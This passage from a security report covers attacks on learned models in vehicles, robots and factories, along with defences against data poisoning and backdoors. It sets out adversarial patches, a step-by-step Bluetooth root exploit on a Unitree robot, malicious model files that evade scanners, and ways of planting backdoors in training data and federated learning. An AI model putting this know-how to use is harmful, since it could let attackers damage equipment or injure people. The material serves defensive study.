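Researchers can measure an attack's effect on the model, by counting wrong detections, or on the whole system, by counting collisions and unwanted stops. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect on the whole system, by running known attacks through tracking, planning and control. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the earlier paper found that attacks could make the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without affecting the car's driving. The 2026 paper also cites an attack that did affect driving, in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring converts the detected lane almost directly into steering, which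 probably leaves fewer chances to correct an error.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, counted both kinds of error in the same simulated drives. They hid a computed stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts, either whole on one person or split between two. The pedestrians stood or walked beside a junction whose stop sign the researchers had removed. They ran each version ten times.

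| Pedestrians | T-shirt | Average stop-sign detections per run | Runs with a full stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, standing | Plain | 10.1 | 0 of 10 |
| One, standing | Computed pattern | 18.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, standing | Computed pattern | 25.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, walking | Plain | 13.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Two, walking | Ordinary camellia | 23.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Two, walking | Computed pattern | 22.3 | 5 of 10 |

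The timing of the false detections apparently mattered more than their number. The version with the most false detections never stopped the car. Walking pedestrians stayed in view for longer, so the false detections slowed the car well before the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

The computed pattern may have contributed little. An ordinary red flower produced about as many false detections, and with ten runs each, the difference between five stops and three, or even one, could be chance. The driving system was also unusual, as it was the only one in a library of 27 that the researchers found to respond properly to stop signs. They suspect that many of the others had learned to give stop signs a low priority because the simulator's competition imposes only a small penalty for running one.

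System-level scores can also be misleading. *AD²* uses a driving score that combines the percentage of the route completed with a penalty for traffic violations. In the simulator's competition, running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8. A car that runs one stop sign and finishes its route would therefore get 80 points, more than the 50 for a car that stops safely halfway.

Physical systems can also often tolerate some errors. *GridAnchor* (2026) injected errors into a group of AI agents that operate a power network. Without protection, the agents carried out an average of 37.7 wrong actions per run, but only 0.07% of the voltage readings fell outside their permitted range.

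### Choosing which model to attack

Attackers can try to get around these corrections by attacking several models in turn. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, November 2026) proposes a way to plan such an attack and to calculate how model errors affect the whole system. The paper is work in progress and reports no measurements of either the errors or their effects.

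They describe a car as a set of states, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating, parking and stopped. Different models decide what happens in each state. The attacker has a probability α of forcing a chosen action, and otherwise the car behaves as usual:

chance of moving to a given state = α × (1 if the chosen action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (usual chance of moving there)

If an attacker can make a car slow down with a probability of 40%, and the car would have slowed anyway 10% of the time, the total chance that it slows is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, or 46%.

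Now suppose the attacker wants the car to stop and can push it from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking with a probability of 0.5. From decelerating, the attacker can force a stop with a probability of 0.6, but from parking only 0.2. Leaving out what the car might do anyway, the first route works 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and the second 10%. The best first move therefore depends on models that the car isn't using yet, and testing the lane-keeping models alone would not reveal it. (The paper's text says that the attacker prefers the route with the lower probability, but its own equation gives the opposite.)

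The car's driving style also matters. A small phantom obstacle may be enough to stop a car that brakes readily for hazards, but if the car tends to overtake, it will drive around the phantom, and the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

The calculation assumes that an attacker knows the car's whole set of states and that a failed attack has no effect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a real attack might instead cause a third action that neither side intended.

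### What makes an error grow

Feedback normally makes errors smaller. If a car is 10 cm off its path and the controller removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, about 1.2 cm remains after 20 steps. If a wrong lane estimate makes each correction add a tenth instead, the deviation grows to about 67 cm over the same 20 steps.

Learned controllers can perform poorly even without an attacker. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) examines networks that train on recordings and then control a machine. Their actions change the situations they meet, so the recordings no longer match those situations and performance falls. An attacker might need to interfere only slightly to move a machine into a situation that its training data barely covers.

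Some mistakes also can't be corrected. A robot can pick up a misplaced part, but it can't undo a cut. If many machines run the same model, they all share its weaknesses.

### The 2026 robotaxi recalls

Three US recalls in 2026 show what perception and planning errors do on public roads. None of them involved an attack. The details come from reports the companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

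The first case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), involved an empty Waymo robotaxi that reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept driving. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt. Slowing down usually leaves time for a better decision, but here nothing corrected the plan before the car entered the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

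Waymo's second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the errors happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Even a perfect sign detector would not prevent the second kind of error, because it occurs in planning.

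Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day, as one would expect from shared software. Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo restricted where its whole fleet could drive on the day of the flood, and its freeway update reached every car in about two weeks. The update makes cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. Waymo also made more remote help available, so it added ways to limit the effects of an error as well as trying to prevent it.

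Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty car drove into the scene of a fire on 20 June, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox identified no injuries and no similar events.

The recalls show that such errors can get past everything meant to keep them from causing harm, even in vehicles that companies monitor closely, but not that an attacker could cause the same errors on purpose.

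### Injuries, damage, faulty products and stoppages

The harm a wrong output causes depends on what is nearby. A robot arm that swings the wrong way may injure a worker, break a tool or hit nothing. Fences and separation distances keep people out of the arm's reach, and lower speeds make collisions less forceful, so all three reduce injury even when the model stays wrong.

Equipment damage can be sudden, as with the flooded robotaxi, or gradual, as with the delayed valve commands in *Baiting AI*.

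Faulty products can do harm long after the attack and far from the factory. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them defective, and poisoning raises the share of defects that inspection misses from 4% to 8%, as in the crack-length example. The plant then ships eight defective parts a day instead of four. If the first failure is discovered after 60 days, about 480 defective parts are in use, scattered among almost 600,000. The manufacturer may have to recall or re-inspect every part shipped in that time.

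A stoppage is the easiest of these harms to notice and usually the easiest to reverse. It is also the one that an attacker can cause by triggering safety systems.

### Stopping as the attacker's goal

A safety function normally stops the machine when it detects danger or when it is uncertain whether it is safe to continue, so an attacker who only wants a stoppage needs to create that uncertainty. In a factory, a false detection of a person at the edge of a robot cell could be enough to stop the robot.

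Safety measures can greatly reduce output. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds (about four hours) of work near a moving person. A conventional controller, which kept to its path and stopped when necessary, completed 41 laps of its task. Another, which could move around the person, completed 994 but strayed badly from its path. An attacker who kept triggering the first controller's safety rule could halt most of its production without causing any unsafe movement. In the power network, a safety filter prevented every voltage violation but also cut generation by 50 MWh.

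Repeated stops can eventually lead to injury because staff may disable the safeguard that triggers them, in the same way that they switch off monitors that raise nuisance alarms. DGUV warns that frequent unwanted triggering gives staff a reason to disable safeguards.

On a road, stopping can itself be dangerous. NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with road users who lack a car's protection, such as cyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox had earlier recalled software that could make its vehicles brake unnecessarily hard. A TechCrunch investigation cited in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* found that Waymo and Zoox test drivers had suffered dozens of injuries in a year, including whiplash from sudden stops.

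A stopped car can also block other people. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. The head of NHTSA has complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). An attacker who could trigger such stops across a fleet might delay an ambulance without causing a collision.

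Designers can make the response gradual so that an attacker gains less. A robot that slows to half speed when someone enters its warning field keeps working, and a car that pulls over leaves the lane clear. But when the hazard is real, a slower response leaves more time for a collision, so the system still has to stop at once when a person is too close.

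## Recorded breaches and what was manipulated in each

No attacker caused the robotaxi recalls. Attackers have disrupted AI training, spread malicious code through AI software and damaged industrial equipment, but mostly without changing what a model had learned. The table sorts eight well-known cases by what the attacker manipulated. None is known to have injured anyone.

| Manipulated | Case | Effect |
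| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned model, its data or its input | ByteDance, 2024 | Disrupted training runs |
| | Deletion at a Beijing company, 2024 | Lost training data and models |
| | Traffic cones on robotaxis, 2023 | Stopped cars |
| Software around the model | Ultralytics, 2024 | Users' computers mined cryptocurrency |
| | Malicious files on model-sharing sites, 2024–2025 | Attackers could run code on users' computers |
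| Ordinary controls | Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Damaged centrifuges |
| | Jeep, 2015 | Researchers took control of a moving car |
| | Triton, 2017 | Plant shutdown |

### Sabotaged training at ByteDance

The sabotage at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, came closest to corrupting a learned model. ByteDance described an attack on training code and did not mention false data, though the Chinese press often calls it poisoning. In a notice of 5 November 2024, summarised in ifeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company accused a former intern of writing and altering code to disrupt his team's training runs in June and July. He didn't need to break in because he worked there. ByteDance said he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

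Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated and said the sabotage affected only research by its commercial technology team, not its main models or online services. It sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The court found a breach of contract and awarded 500,000 yuan, according to 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

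The former intern admits interfering with a colleague's work but denies poisoning anything. He says he used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports that former colleagues claim the tampering lasted from March to 30 July 2024 and looked like hardware trouble. He had not publicly answered their detailed claims when the article was published, so how long the sabotage lasted and whether he tried to hide it remain in dispute.

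No account describes a finished model that made an error the attacker had chosen. In NIST's terms, the incident was closer to an availability attack than to inserted bias or a backdoor. It still confirms that an insider can interfere with training at a large AI company. If the colleagues are right, experienced engineers can also spend months mistaking sabotage for faulty equipment.

### Deleted data and traffic cones

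In September 2024, an engineer at another Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of data belonging to its AI games department. He used his old account to log in to a group of servers that his own department had just stopped using, and erased a whole directory. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion after 17 hours, but by then the games department had lost years of training material and its own image-generation models.

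Prosecutors concluded that the engineer wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, but he said he thought the files were no longer needed. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal. China's top prosecutor's office called it Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of an AI model, according to stheadline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Nothing suggests that he altered data to make a model misbehave. Missing files are much easier to notice than a few false labels, which leave the dataset looking complete.

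In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of driverless taxis stopped Waymo and Cruise cars without any computer access, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The activists published videos of the method, and Waymo condemned it as vandalism.

Putting cones on the cars' bonnets counts as an attack on a model's input, but it isn't evidence that any model misread that input. Stopping is a reasonable response to a solid object on the bonnet, and the protesters exploited that response.

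### Malicious code in packages and model files

Ultralytics publishes a free software package for training and running YOLO object detectors, the family that includes the YOLOv5 model from the road-sign tests. In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into four releases of the package. They proposed changes to the project under names written so that its automated build system would run them as commands. This let them add code while the system assembled the package, so a developer who read the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

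The added code mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people who installed the package. Ultralytics and the Python Package Index, the service that distributed the package, both confirmed the attack, and there were no reports of injuries or altered detectors. The attackers apparently wanted computing power, but they controlled software that many developers use to train vision models, and they could have used the same access to change the training code. An inspection or driving company that installed such a release would then have trained a compromised model even if its data was clean.

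Model files can carry malicious code too. Some common formats store a model as instructions for rebuilding it, and a computer that opens the file can also run commands hidden among them. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. One file opened a remote connection that would have given its author control of the user's computer. Some of the files may have been security researchers' experiments, since that connection led to an address on a Korean research network. In 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more malicious models that had got past the site's scanner.

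Unlike a backdoor in a model, a malicious file of this kind runs its code as soon as someone opens it, whether or not the model's input contains a trigger. The model itself may work normally. A scanner that looks for hidden commands can approve a file whose parameters contain a backdoor, because the backdoor consists only of numbers.

### UniBLEed: taking over a humanoid robot

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Each gives the attacker root access (full control) to the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. Paganini (2026) quotes the write-up at length in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

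The first way requires access to the robot's network. The robot's chatbot accepts uploaded documents without properly checking their file names, so an attacker can save a file in a folder that another program trusts and have that program run it.

The second starts over Bluetooth, within radio range of the robot:

1. The attacker's device asks the robot for its encrypted key. The robot sends it without requiring the devices to pair.
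2. Unitree's cloud service decrypts the key for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owns the robot.
3. The attacker uses the key to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network that the attacker controls.
4. The attacker sends the robot's Bluetooth software more data than it has reserved space for, which overwrites nearby memory and gives the attacker root access. The first flaw helps by revealing where in memory the software is running.

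Both flaws have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, republishes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists the network flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10, and its *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the Bluetooth flaw's as 7.7. Both entries cover firmware up to version 1.5.2. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also showed that one hacked robot could attack another, but tested this only with two robots in the same room.

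Neither flaw is in a learned model, but Laflamme writes that an attacker with root access could replace or backdoor the robot's image-recognition models, tamper with its perception and movement software, or disable collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so a collision could cause serious injury. He lists these attacks as possibilities, and the published accounts don't describe a test with an altered model.

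An attacker with root access can also move the robot directly, so a backdoor in its model would mainly help them act later or avoid suspicion. The backdoor might remain after a firmware update fixed the flaw that let the attacker in, unless the update also replaced the model file.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains. New firmware followed on 1 September and reportedly blocks the whole attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

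Laflamme praised Unitree's response and received a bounty. The 2025 disclosure of UniPwn, an earlier Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots, went less smoothly. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics accuses Unitree of ignoring researchers' warnings.

Other makers have left similar gaps. In February 2026, an engineer building his own remote control for a DJI robot vacuum found that he could control about 6,700 of the vacuums, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. A more serious case for workplaces is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a password, steer it, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency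 stop. A second flaw let an attacker on the local network lock out the real operator. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

### A database of robot weaknesses

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. The security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, with data up to 16 November.

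- Of 1,134 assessed weaknesses, attackers could use 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
- Of the 255 weaknesses specific to robots, attackers could use 167 (65.5%) over a network with no login and no mistake by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

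These figures count flaws, not attacks or robots. A flaw in a rarely used model counts as much as a flaw in a popular one, and the totals depend on which products researchers chose to examine. The group describes the last figure as its own assessment of what could happen. The fix rate may be too low, because a company can repair a flaw without announcing it.

VicOne sells security products, so it benefits from concern about robots. The wide gap in fixes between robots and AI software is still plausible, because a cloud provider can repair its own servers in a day, as with the missing ownership check, while a robot's owner may have to install new firmware. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an earlier database that began with more than 280 flaws.

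### Five ways into a smart factory

A factory robot often shares a network with many other machines. Maggi and Pogliani, in *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, tested how an attacker could move through such a network. They worked for the university Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, which also owns VicOne. They targeted a teaching factory in Milan worth about €250,000, with seven stations, a conveyor belt and a Mitsubishi robot. It makes toy mobile phones with the same kind of equipment as a commercial plant.

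They built a working attack for each of five routes:

- **Add-ins for engineering software.** Some suppliers distribute extensions through app stores. A malicious one can take over the computer where engineers program the machines, and from there alter the machines' programs.
- **Custom connected devices.** Engineers often build these with other people's code libraries. A malicious library can stop production until someone finds the device and removes it.
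- **Mobile control panels.** Some of these apps contain built-in passwords or communicate with the plant insecurely.
- **The production database.** The manufacturing execution system turns orders into instructions for each station. A small change to its data can damage the products.
- **Robot programs.** Industrial robots can run general computing tasks, so an attacker can hide malicious instructions among legitimate ones.

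The database attack is the closest to data poisoning. If someone changed a stored drilling depth, the drill would work as instructed and still ruin the part. The attacker wouldn't need to train a model on false data, and the change would take effect with the next order instead of after the next round of training.

None of the five attacks targeted a learned model. Attackers could reach one by some of the same routes, though, because a hacked engineering computer may also have access to an inspection model or its stored images.

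Maggi and Pogliani studied what an attacker could do once inside, and didn't investigate every way of getting in. For example, they assumed that an attacker could send false messages that seemed to come from the business network. They considered remote entry relatively unlikely at the time, because many plants kept their machines on separate networks, but they expected this separation to weaken. They cite a ransomware infection that halted production at a major chip factory in 2018 as an example of an attack that spread from office computers to production.

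### Stuxnet, Triton and the Jeep

The best-documented attack to damage industrial equipment is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which was cut off from the internet. The worm probably arrived on infected USB drives or contractors' computers. It reprogrammed the Siemens controllers that regulated the centrifuges, making the rotors spin too fast at some times and too slowly at others.

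While Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at an Iranian plant, it replayed recordings of normal readings, so the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Symantec analysts and the engineer Ralph Langner worked out how the code did this. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that software had caused problems with some centrifuges, and outside experts estimate that the plant lost about 1,000.

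Stuxnet changed ordinary control programs rather than a learned model, and it falsified the readings that people relied on by replaying signals from normal operation. A learned anomaly detector might not have helped, because if it had received only those signals, it would have classified the plant as healthy.

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached an engineering computer connected to its safety controllers. These controllers shut the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers tried to reprogram them, but some of the controllers detected an error and stopped the plant. The security company FireEye published its investigation that December, and Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, confirmed the attack.

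Triton shows that attackers can target the safety functions meant to limit harm from a wrong model output, although it did not attack a learned model either. If the attackers had disabled the controllers without stopping the plant, a later fault or attack could have caused an explosion or a gas leak.

In a 2015 demonstration, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep driven by a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to take part. They reached the car's entertainment system over the mobile phone network and used it to send commands to the electronics that control the engine and brakes. They cut the car's power on a public motorway and later disabled its brakes at low speed, and it slid into a ditch. The journalist was unhurt, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

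Unlike the laboratory attacks on road signs and sensors, those commands bypassed anything the car might have perceived.

### No confirmed case of physical harm

Attackers have damaged equipment through its ordinary controls, and learned models have contributed to accidents where there was no attacker. None of the cases here involves poisoning or a backdoor that led to physical harm. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* also found no known poisoning incidents in 2024, but it concentrated on vehicles. This section lists well-known cases and does not draw on a systematic search of incident databases, so a documented case may exist elsewhere.

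A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. A narrow inserted bias barely changes ordinary test results, and a physical trigger may be gone by the time anyone investigates. If a poisoned inspection model passes a cracked part that later breaks, the manufacturer will probably blame normal error, because even an unpoisoned model misses some cracks. To confirm poisoning, investigators would need the exact model that inspected the part and the data it was trained on. They could then retrain the model without the suspicious examples and see whether the error disappeared. A factory that retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version has discarded this evidence. A company that did find poisoning might also not report it unless the law required it to.

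Conventional sabotage has also gone unnoticed. Stuxnet was active at Natanz for at least a year before anyone identified it. The Saudi plant shut down in June 2017, but the operator reportedly blamed a mechanical fault, and Triton was exposed only after a second shutdown two months later.

None of this is evidence that a hidden case exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that such an attack has caused physical harm, and that an attack of this kind would become public 20% of the time. The chance that it happened and stayed secret is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, and the chance that it never happened is 95%. If no case has become public, the probability that one happened is:

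0.04 / (0.04 + 0.95) ≈ 4.0%

If 90% of such attacks would become public, the same calculation gives 0.5%. A lack of public reports is weak evidence against attacks that are hard to detect, but it is never evidence that they have happened.

Another, simpler explanation for the lack of known cases is that attackers have had easier options. The people behind Stuxnet and Triton could reprogram controllers directly, and the protesters in San Francisco needed only traffic cones. Poisoning is slower and less certain to work, and it mainly suits attackers who can reach the data but not the machine, or who want the damage to look like an accident. Until recently, few machines relied on learned models to control their movements, so such attackers had few targets.

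## Technical defences and their limits

Developers can defend a learned component by protecting its training data, by checking or repairing the finished model, or by limiting what the model can do while the machine runs. Each defence depends on an assumption and usually fails against attacks that violate that assumption.

| Where it acts | Defence | What it assumes | Main cost | What gets past it |
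| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Provenance records, signed data | The people who made the data were honest | Records for every example | A contractor who signs his own false labels |
| Data | Label audits | A reviewer can recognise a false label | Paying for labels twice | Borderline labels; clean-label poisoning |
| Data | Outlier filtering | Poisoned examples look unusual | A trusted clean sample | False labels on ordinary images |
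| Data | Robust averaging | Most participants are honest and have similar data | Loss of unusual but honest data | Small shifts in every round |
| Data and model | Partition voting | The attacker controls few examples | Accuracy | A larger number of examples |
| Model | Signed weights | The supplier was honest and kept its key secret | Managing keys | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Model | Backdoor scanning | The backdoor leaves a known kind of trace | Clean images, computing time | An unfamiliar type of trigger |
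| Model | Pruning, retraining | Clean data can reach the backdoor | Some accuracy | A backdoor in parts that retraining barely changes |
| Run time | Input checks | Attacked inputs behave differently | Delay, false alarms | A trigger on the object the robot handles |
| Run time | Comparison across sensors | The attacker can't fool several at once | More sensors | Fake signs, which only the camera reads |
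| Run time | Independent safety function | Engineers can define danger in advance | Stoppages | A wrong movement within all limits |

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a supplier combines the file's checksum with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the secret key's owner approved exactly this file. If someone changes a single label or parameter afterwards, the check fails. A signature gives stronger protection than a checksum on a download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can often replace the checksum too.

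A signature therefore proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't prove that nobody tampered with the training. A supplier can sign a model after planting a backdoor in it, or without knowing that its training data was poisoned. In the Ultralytics case, the attackers added their code while the build system was assembling the package, so a signature made at the end of the build would have covered the malicious code.

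Checking the model when it loads also doesn't protect the copy in the device's memory, where an attacker may be able to flip individual bits. Abbasi and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards against this, along with provenance controls and audits of the parameters.

Provenance records can show who recorded and labelled each example, and which data, code and settings produced each model. They don't stop a dishonest contractor from adding false labels, because they identify who made a label, not whether it is correct. But they let the developer find everything he labelled and retrain the model without it.

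### Checking labels and filtering images

A label audit can be a random sample that a second person labels again. In the subpopulation attack on CIFAR-10, false examples made up about 0.5% of the training set. If a reviewer recognises every false label, the probability of finding at least one is:

- 100 labels checked: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%
- 600 labels checked: 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the attacker picks borderline cases and the reviewer recognises only a third of the false labels, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 1,800 checks. Finding one doesn't identify the others, but provenance records show whose labels to check next.

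Outlier filters search for poisoned images automatically. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for trigger patches in the training images of object detectors. The team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, was interested in detectors for military vehicles. Their autoencoder learns to rebuild ordinary photographs. The filter then measures the rebuilding error in every 25 × 25 pixel square of a new image, and flags the image if its largest error is unusually high compared with those of known clean images.

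The researchers pasted 25 × 25 pixel patches into 320 × 320 pixel images. They report results mainly as AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filter reached 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs and 0.941 on one of military and civilian vehicles.

The researchers report 95% accuracy on one of the everyday image collections, but they don't give separate detection and false-alarm rates. Half of the test images were poisoned, so the share of poisoned images missed and the share of clean images wrongly flagged must add up to about 10%. Suppose each is 5%, and a developer filters 10,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned. The filter flags 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Only 16% of the flagged images are poisoned, but a person has to check 590 images instead of 10,000.

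The filter needs some images that the developer knows to be clean, though 99 were enough for the vehicle collection. The researchers have not yet tested whether removing the flagged images would prevent a backdoor. The attack they were defending against was also weak on their vehicle images. Its success rate peaked at 52.2%, with 40% of the training data poisoned. At that point the detector's F1 score on clean images had fallen from 94.2% to 71.5%, a large enough drop for an ordinary test to expose the attack.

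Liezenga and colleagues also tried several anomaly detectors designed for industrial inspection. Three did no better than chance on everyday photographs, probably because these methods rely on images being nearly identical. One needed more than 100 GB of memory. The detectors might work better on production-line images, but there a filter could also remove images of rare cracks, which are outliers too, and leave the inspection model with fewer defects to learn from.

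### Robust averaging

In the federated learning example, an attacker at one of five factories sent a crack-length limit of 7.0 mm to raise the shared limit from 2.0 to 3.0 mm. A server can prevent this by using the median, the middle value, instead of the average. Suppose the four honest factories send 1.90, 1.95, 2.00 and 2.10 mm. With the attacker's 7.0 mm included, the average is 2.99 mm, but the median is 2.00 mm. Whatever the attacker sends, the median stays between 1.95 and 2.00 mm.

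Using the median fails once attackers control more than half of the contributions. If the server weights the factories by how many parts they claim to have, one attacker who overstates that number may be enough. Using the median also excludes contributions from honest factories with unusual products. If one of them makes thicker parts and needs a limit of 3.0 mm, the shared model will never learn that limit.

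Real models have millions of parameters, and an attacker can shift many of them slightly in every round while keeping each one within the range that honest participants submit. Abbasi and colleagues describe another way around such checks, in which several participants each contribute one piece of a trigger pattern so that none of them stands out.

### Partition voting

Most defences rest on experiments with known attacks. Partition voting comes with a proof. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use these steps:

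1. Compute a number from each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k slices.
2. Train a separate model on each slice.
3. In use, give the input to all k models and take the most common answer.

Each example goes into only one slice, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one model. An example's slice depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another to a different slice.

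Suppose 1,000 models examine a part. Of these, 700 vote "defective", 200 vote "good" and 100 vote "unclear image". In the worst case, a poisoned example turns one "defective" vote into a "good" vote. The count becomes 699 to 201, and the margin shrinks from 500 to 498. After 249 poisoned examples, "defective" still wins by 451 to 449. The 250th produces a tie, which a fixed rule decides. In general:

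poisoned examples tolerated ≈ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

This counts examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different slice, so the same margin tolerates only about 125 alterations.

The proof covers wrong labels, clean-label poisoning and backdoors, whatever the attacker knows. It doesn't cover evasion. If a sticker on the part would fool models trained on clean data, the models' vote will be wrong even if no training data was poisoned.

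### The loss of accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi report these results:

| Images | Number of models | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
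| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

With 100 models, each is trained on only about 390 traffic signs of 43 types, or about nine of each type. Their predictions then differ so often that the guarantee weakens and accuracy falls. By comparison, every network that Pavlitska and colleagues trained on the whole sign collection classified at least 96% of unaltered signs correctly.

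Twenty changes are about 0.05% of the sign collection, and a contractor handling a tenth of the labels could make far more. A variant does much better when only the labels can be false. It trains every model on all the pictures and divides only the labels among them. With 400 models, accuracy on traffic signs was 95.80%, and half of the test images would still be classified correctly despite 176 false labels. The variant suits factory inspection because false labels caused most of the damage in the steel study. However, 176 labels are 0.45% of the collection, while the steel attack used up to 12%.

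Splitting the training data among several models reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this defence on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.53% with one model to 35.92% with three and 18.29% with sixteen. Because they also made each model smaller, total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, but classifying the test images took roughly six to eight times as long. On data arranged as a network, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that splitting the data into 100 slices reduced accuracy to just over 20%, though the paper's own training method restored it to between 70% and 80%.

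Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the number of slices by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples an accurate model needs. A factory with 2,000 inspection images could train four models if each needed 500. Even if all four agreed, the guarantee would cover at most two poisoned images.

Voting often helps beyond what the proof covers. With sixteen models, voting can guarantee an answer against at most eight changes, but when Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned images, it still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 70% to 23%. With 384 images, it made almost no difference (98% against 97%). *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) used 20 language models on data that was 10% poisoned, and attack success fell from 9–47% to 0–3%.

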